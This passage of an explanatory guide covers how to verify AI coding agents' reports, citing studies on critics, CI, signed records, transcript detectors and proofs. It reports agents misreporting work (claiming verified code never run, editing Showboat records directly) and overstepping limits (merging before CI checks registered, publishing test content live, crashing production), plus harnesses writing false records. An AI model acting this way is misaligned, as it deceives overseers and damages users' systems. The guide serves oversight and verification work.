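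The first two are easy to notice because the program won't start or the login fails. The others are more dangerous. Mattermost was running, its health check passed and the attacker's account worked, yet the attack failed, as it would on a system without the flaw. A checker who stopped at that point would have wrongly recorded a real vulnerability as "not reproduced" instead of "inconclusive".

The agent solved all six problems in 65 turns and 18 minutes. It found the missing plugin in Mattermost's own files and installed it, and it read the source code to write a version of the attack that worked. It also saved notes that could speed up later tests of Mattermost. However, it wrote the note about the plugin to cover every 9.x version after trying only one, so a later agent should check that the note still holds.

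An agent that keeps changing the system until an attack succeeds can also make the opposite mistake, by switching off a protection or giving the attacker too much access. It could then produce a false demonstration like those for React2Shell. Installing the Mattermost plugin was reasonable because the claim was about that plugin. But the agent's configuration also let anyone create an account. If a company gives accounts only to its employees, the flaw is still real but less urgent, because a stranger would first have to obtain an account.

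As with any other reproduction, the record should list what the agent changed. In the Mattermost case, it would show that the flaw was real although the steps as written did not work. Sfaxi and Guillaume don't describe a run on a patched version. Once the system is working, the agent could easily install the fixed release with the same settings and repeat the attack. They also don't report how often their system reaches a wrong verdict, and their company has a commercial interest in it. Their example is a good reason to check the set-up before believing a failed attack, but a maintainer would need to try the system on reports with known answers before letting it close any.

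## Who should run the check, and how much to check

A work report can be checked by the agent that wrote it, a second agent, a CI service or a person. How strongly a checker's agreement supports the report depends on what the checker shares with the agent that wrote it, because a mistake in something both rely on can mislead both.

The resumed agent in Jarmak's account made this mistake when it trusted several signs of progress that all came from one failed attempt.

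Separate agents can also rely on the same source. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of how well AI reviewers find bugs, describes a faulty change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers. A code comment and the pull request description both stated the intended behaviour, but the code did not implement it. Every model in the study endorsed the faulty line. More reviewers would not have helped if they had trusted the same two statements. As Jarmak puts it, voting counts endorsements, and five agents can all repeat the same nonexistent command option.

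### What each checker shares with the agent

| Checker | What it shares with the agent | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, asked again | The conversation, its reading of the task and its machine | A second look |
| A second agent with the first one's notes | The first agent's account of what it did and why | New tests, if it runs the program |
| A second agent that starts fresh | The request and the code, and perhaps the same underlying model | Its own reading of the request |
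| An AI that reads the transcript | The record of the first agent's session | A comparison of each claim with that record |
| A CI service | The tests and settings, if the agent wrote them | A run on another machine |
| A person | The agent's account, if they read only the report | Knowledge of what users need, and a trial of the software |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared the first three. They ran seven coding models on selected tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs. In some setups, the agent had to recheck its own work before finishing. In others, a separate model, the critic, started with an empty conversation. It received the task and access to the agent's files, ran its own checks and sent its findings back to the agent for repair.

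The critic raised the share of solved tasks by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified, at a total cost of at most 1.25 times that of the agent alone. The best self-checking version gained 6.0 and 6.2 points, respectively, but self-checking versions cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as the agent alone.

In one task, an agent had to replace a COBOL program with a Python one. Its own comparisons of the two programs all passed. The critic tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python program wrote a minus sign where the COBOL program wrote none, which broke the record format. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed the benchmark's tests.

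The critic was always the same model, and it was not one of the seven coding models. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of a fresh start from the benefit of a different model. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) used a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, to review 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not reliably better than a single review there. Even the fresh sessions found only 27% of the errors. A fresh start alone therefore seems to help modestly.

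It is also unclear whether the second agent should see the first agent's notes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, critics that saw the full session did better on Terminal-Bench, had no consistent advantage on SWE-bench Verified, and did worse on visual tasks that people judged. They also cost 29 to 43% more to run on the two coding benchmarks. A checker can get some of the benefit of each approach by choosing a test based on the original request before opening the notes to see what the agent tried.

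### A second agent's approval

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports much worse results for AI reviewers. Ten models each judged 2,180 finished pieces of work, half of them wrong, and were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong work. The other three were stricter but rejected 41 to 58% of the correct work.

The two results are compatible because the reviewers had different jobs. BOBA's reviewers had to accept or reject the work, while Zhang and colleagues' critics supplied findings that the agent could test before acting on them. Testing a false finding wastes some time, but a false approval lets a fault through, so a second agent is more useful for finding inputs that make the program fail than for giving a final verdict. If the second agent reports that returning a child's ticket refunds €15 instead of €10, the theatre's colleague can try that return without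 trusting either agent.

AI reviewers may not look for such inputs unless someone tells them to. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the reviewers ran code in only about 8% of their steps. It also helps to confirm that the review took place. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a second model's review counts only if the system can show that the reviewer received all the material and gave a usable answer. A test of the researchers' own software showed that it could count a cancelled review as complete.

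### CI results that never arrived

A CI service's results don't depend on the agent's explanation, but a team can mistake missing results for passing ones. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes building a social app with Claude Code. For a few seconds after a pull request opened, GitHub had not yet registered the required checks, so it allowed a merge. The agent pushed its changes, opened the pull request and merged it within that gap. Meiklejohn noticed because merged pull requests showed no checks. Some of the checks later failed on code already in the main branch.

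This is one developer's experience, but any team can guard against the same problem by treating a missing result as inconclusive. The merge rule should require that a named check has passed on the exact revision being merged, since "no failed checks" is also true when no checks have run.

CI results can also change by chance. Jarmak cites a study of 1,960 open-source Java projects in which developers reran 3.2% of builds on the same code, and about two-thirds of those reruns changed the outcome. Developers probably reran the builds they already suspected, so most CI results are more stable than those reruns suggest. But if an agent reruns a failing check until it passes, the pass may be due to chance, so the record should list every attempt.

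### What a person adds

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people can't review code as fast as agents produce it. It proposes that independent agents review the code instead, and that people step in only when an agent is uncertain or a change exceeds a set level of risk. The argument is strongest against reading diffs, where people easily miss subtle errors. BOBA's results suggest that review by agents is weak too, at least when the second agent only approves or rejects.

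People also have the advantage of being able to use the software and see what happens. BOBA gave agents projects of 20 consecutive requests, each building on the last. Working alone, the agents completed 51% of the projects on average. Completion rose to 59% when the researchers followed each failed request with one message, saying only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair. For two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the message that didn't name them.

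The messages in this experiment came from hidden tests, so a person who overlooks faults would help less than the tests did. But the theatre's box-office manager can return a ticket and report that the customer got 20 cents without knowing how to program, and that report is more useful than a developer's opinion that the diff looks fine.

### Records that the agent cannot change

Nobody can watch every run, so checkers often rely on a record of what happened. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built*, describes Showboat, a tool for making such records. The agent gives Showboat a command, and Showboat runs it and adds the command and its output to a document. The agent can also add notes and screenshots. A person can read the resulting demonstration of the new feature in a few minutes.

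Showboat, not the agent, copies each command's output into the document, so the agent has fewer chances to misreport it. But the document is an ordinary text file, and Willison has seen agents edit it directly, so the output it shows may never have come from a command. Showboat can rerun a document's commands and look for changes, although Willison has doubts about that feature's design. A colleague who reran the commands on a clean machine would be reproducing the result instead of trusting the file.

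A record is therefore stronger evidence if something other than the agent writes it and stores it where the agent can't change it. In the theatre's case, the CI service's log of the tests on 9be07d3 meets that standard if the agent has no permission to edit or delete it, but a copy in the agent's report doesn't.

In Song's study, the session that ran the experiment also transcribed the results into files. Song later found that, for one run of the single self-review, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote those files. He could no longer confirm that they were real output, so he excluded the run. Including it would have made the fresh session's advantage over a single self-review statistically significant.

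A session record can be incomplete even if the model has no access to it. The harness, the program that carries out an agent's commands, usually records the session too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in all of them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one command at a time. When a model sent several, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. This left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and nothing in those records showed that anything was missing.

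### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a reader confirm who issued a record and detect later changes. A signed build record can include the revision a CI service built and a digest, a short code computed from the finished program. If anyone alters the program, its digest changes. The theatre's colleague can compute the digest of the program on staging and compare it with the one in the record. A match shows that staging has the program built from 9be07d3, provided the agent had no access to the signing key and could not change the build instructions.

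Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose extending such records to agents' sessions, so that each commit has a signed link to the logs behind it. They work for the software company JFrog, and they describe a design but report no results from its use. They note that a valid signature shows who issued a statement, but the statement may still be false or leave out important facts.

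Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records in 28 runs. The harness protected each record with a hash chain, a series of digests that exposes later changes. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

Careful reading was a poor substitute. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, one AI reader noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered records. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, noticed 37%. The researchers then compared a further set of records with a log, kept outside the harness, of the messages between the harness and the model. This exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

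Another party often already has such a second record. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service on the receiving end of an agent's action sign a receipt for it. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge the receipt without the service's key. At the theatre, the payment company's account already provides much of this protection. If it lists a refund of €0.20, an entry of €20 in the agent's log doesn't change that record.

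### A detector that reads transcripts

Yang and colleagues built an AI checker, FaithDetector, that compares an agent's report with the record of the session up to that point. It uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each checkable claim, look for supporting or conflicting evidence, and label the claim faithful or unfaithful, with a reason. Its guide to what to look for is the researchers' catalogue of false claims, which includes real results that belong to a different revision. It has no access to the user's later complaints.

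For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The counts in this table are derived from the published percentages:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
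| Unfaithful claims found, out of about 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |

A developer using FaithDetector would have had to follow up 463 alarms instead of 2,356 claims. About 3% of the claims it did not flag were unfaithful, compared with a fifth of all claims. In one report, an agent said that a list had "infinite scroll", but users had to press a button to load more items. FaithDetector caught this error, but the simple request did not.

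Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from requiring too much evidence. One agent said that installing a project's libraries had created a lock file, as it normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked at the file afterwards. The results come only from public projects, and the researchers warn that their labels may share errors with the detector.

A transcript reader sees only what the session recorded. If the theatre's agent tested refunds only with a mock, the reader can tell that the claim about real refunds lacks support, but not whether the payment company will read the amount as euros or cents. The reader also can't tell that staging crashed an hour after the report, or that the harness dropped part of the session. The original machine is gone too, and Yang and colleagues note that a transcript is not enough to restore it. The detector is therefore a good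 way to choose which claims to reproduce, but a claim it labels faithful can still be false.

### Proofs that anyone can rerun

For some claims, an agent can supply a proof, written in a formal language, that the program has a stated property. A separate program, the proof checker, accepts the proof only if every step follows. A proof can cover all the inputs its statement describes, while tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. Anyone with the files can run the checker again, so it doesn't matter whether an agent wrote the proof.

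*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents using GPT-5.6 Luna wrote such proofs. The grading software accepted 270 of 372 attempts when the agents had no extra guidance and 312 of 372 when they had it. It usually allowed 35 seconds per proof. A failed attempt wastes computer time, but the agent's explanations can't get it accepted. The software also checked each proof's structure and coverage, since a valid proof may not cover everything the task required.

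Developers wrote proofs of this kind for important software well before coding agents existed. In 2009, the team behind seL4, the core of an operating system, completed a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification says.

A proof establishes only the exact statement that was proved. Suppose an agent proves that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, and it doesn't show that the program's answers are right.

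A checker should therefore read the statement first, especially if the agent wrote it. At the theatre, an agent could prove that a refund never exceeds the order's total, but the faulty division that refunds €15 for a €10 ticket would still satisfy that statement. A better statement is that each refund equals the price the customer paid for the returned ticket. Even that doesn't specify whether the amount is in euros or cents unless someone includes the payment company's unit.

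### Which claims to check first

A team can rank claims by the harm a false one would cause and the effort of checking it. The theatre's ranking might look like this:

| Claim | Harm if false | Cost of checking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds pay the right amount | Customers lose money | Ten minutes with the test account | Check every change that affects payments |
| The database change keeps old bookings | The theatre may lose data for good | An hour on a copy of the database | Check before it reaches production |
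| The new version is on staging | Later checks test the wrong code | Less than a minute | Always check |
| All tests pass | Faults reach the next stage | Little, since CI runs them | Check automatically |
| The agent updated 14 help pages | A few pages are out of date | Five minutes | Check a sample |

The list should start with what users do, because an agent's report tends to focus on its latest work. In Meiklejohn's project, Claude wrote 154 tests for features such as badges and tournaments. None of them submitted a post through the app's own form, which was the main thing its users did.

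Claims of success also deserve more attention than admissions of failure. In Wang and colleagues' study, the agents' records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted incomplete work or failure. In four of those nine, the agent claimed that its code worked or that it had verified the code, but it had never run the final version.

A claim ranks higher for checking if more work will depend on it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, agents failed the next request 18 percentage points more often after one unnoticed mistake. This was partly because those requests were harder, but on the same requests, agents failed 9 to 19 points less often when they started from the developers' correct code. It is therefore better to check the refund fix before asking for ticket exchanges than to check both at the end.

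### Sampling the rest

For the low-ranked claims, the team can check a random sample. If a share *p* of claims is false, the chance that *n* random claims include at least one false one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same arithmetic as for repeated runs of an occasional bug:

| Share of claims that are false | Chance that ten claims reveal one | Claims needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 89% | 14 |
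| 1 in 20 | 40% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 299 |

Ten checks will usually find at least one false claim if the agent is wrong a fifth of the time, but usually won't if it is wrong a twentieth of the time. Ten true claims in a row are not very reassuring, because an agent that is wrong a quarter of the time would still produce such a run about 6% of the time.

The formula assumes that claims are false independently of one another, but false claims tend to cluster. Yang and colleagues' reports had nearly six claims each, and about a fifth of all claims were unfaithful. If the unfaithful claims had been scattered at random, roughly 70% of reports would have contained at least one, but only 37% did. The team should therefore draw its sample from many reports, and when it finds a false claim, it should check the rest of that report.

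The sample should also include claims that no detector flagged. Jarmak warns that a team that reviews only flagged work never finds out what its automatic checks miss. Even a well-chosen sample measures only how reliable the agent is in general. One harmful claim outside the sample could still hurt the theatre, so the claims at the top of the ranking need a check every time.

### The case against checking everything

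If a team receives 20 reports a day with six claims each, checking every claim for ten minutes would take 20 hours of work a day. Jarmak notes that a stream of nearly identical requests trains reviewers to approve by reflex, so checking trivial claims can make them less careful with important ones.

Extra automatic checks bring smaller and smaller gains. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Terminal-Bench, agents solved 62.7% of tasks with one critic, 64.4% with two and 65.8% with four. Using four critics instead of one raised the total cost by a third.

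Checks can also do damage. One agent in that study, told to recheck its work, published test content to a website's live branches and left it there, so it failed the task. Meiklejohn asked Claude to measure how much of the app the tests covered. Claude put part of the measuring code into the production program, which crashed on startup and took the site down.

False alarms are less harmful if they are rare. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* tested this by sometimes telling two of the models that correct work had failed. About 98% of the needless repairs left the work correct. Rejecting 10% of correct work lowered project completion by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half cancelled most of the benefit of the checks.

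A rough calculation can often show whether a check is worth running. Suppose one in five statements about the number of updated pages is wrong, and each error takes ten minutes to sort out. The expected loss is two minutes per statement, so a five-minute check isn't worthwhile. If one in twenty refund fixes is wrong, but each wrong one leaves the theatre with 20 hours of corrections and complaints, the expected loss is an hour per fix, and a ten-minute check is easily worthwhile. The calculation is less useful for irreversible losses, such as deleted bookings, because a low average loss doesn't help a theatre that has lost its records.
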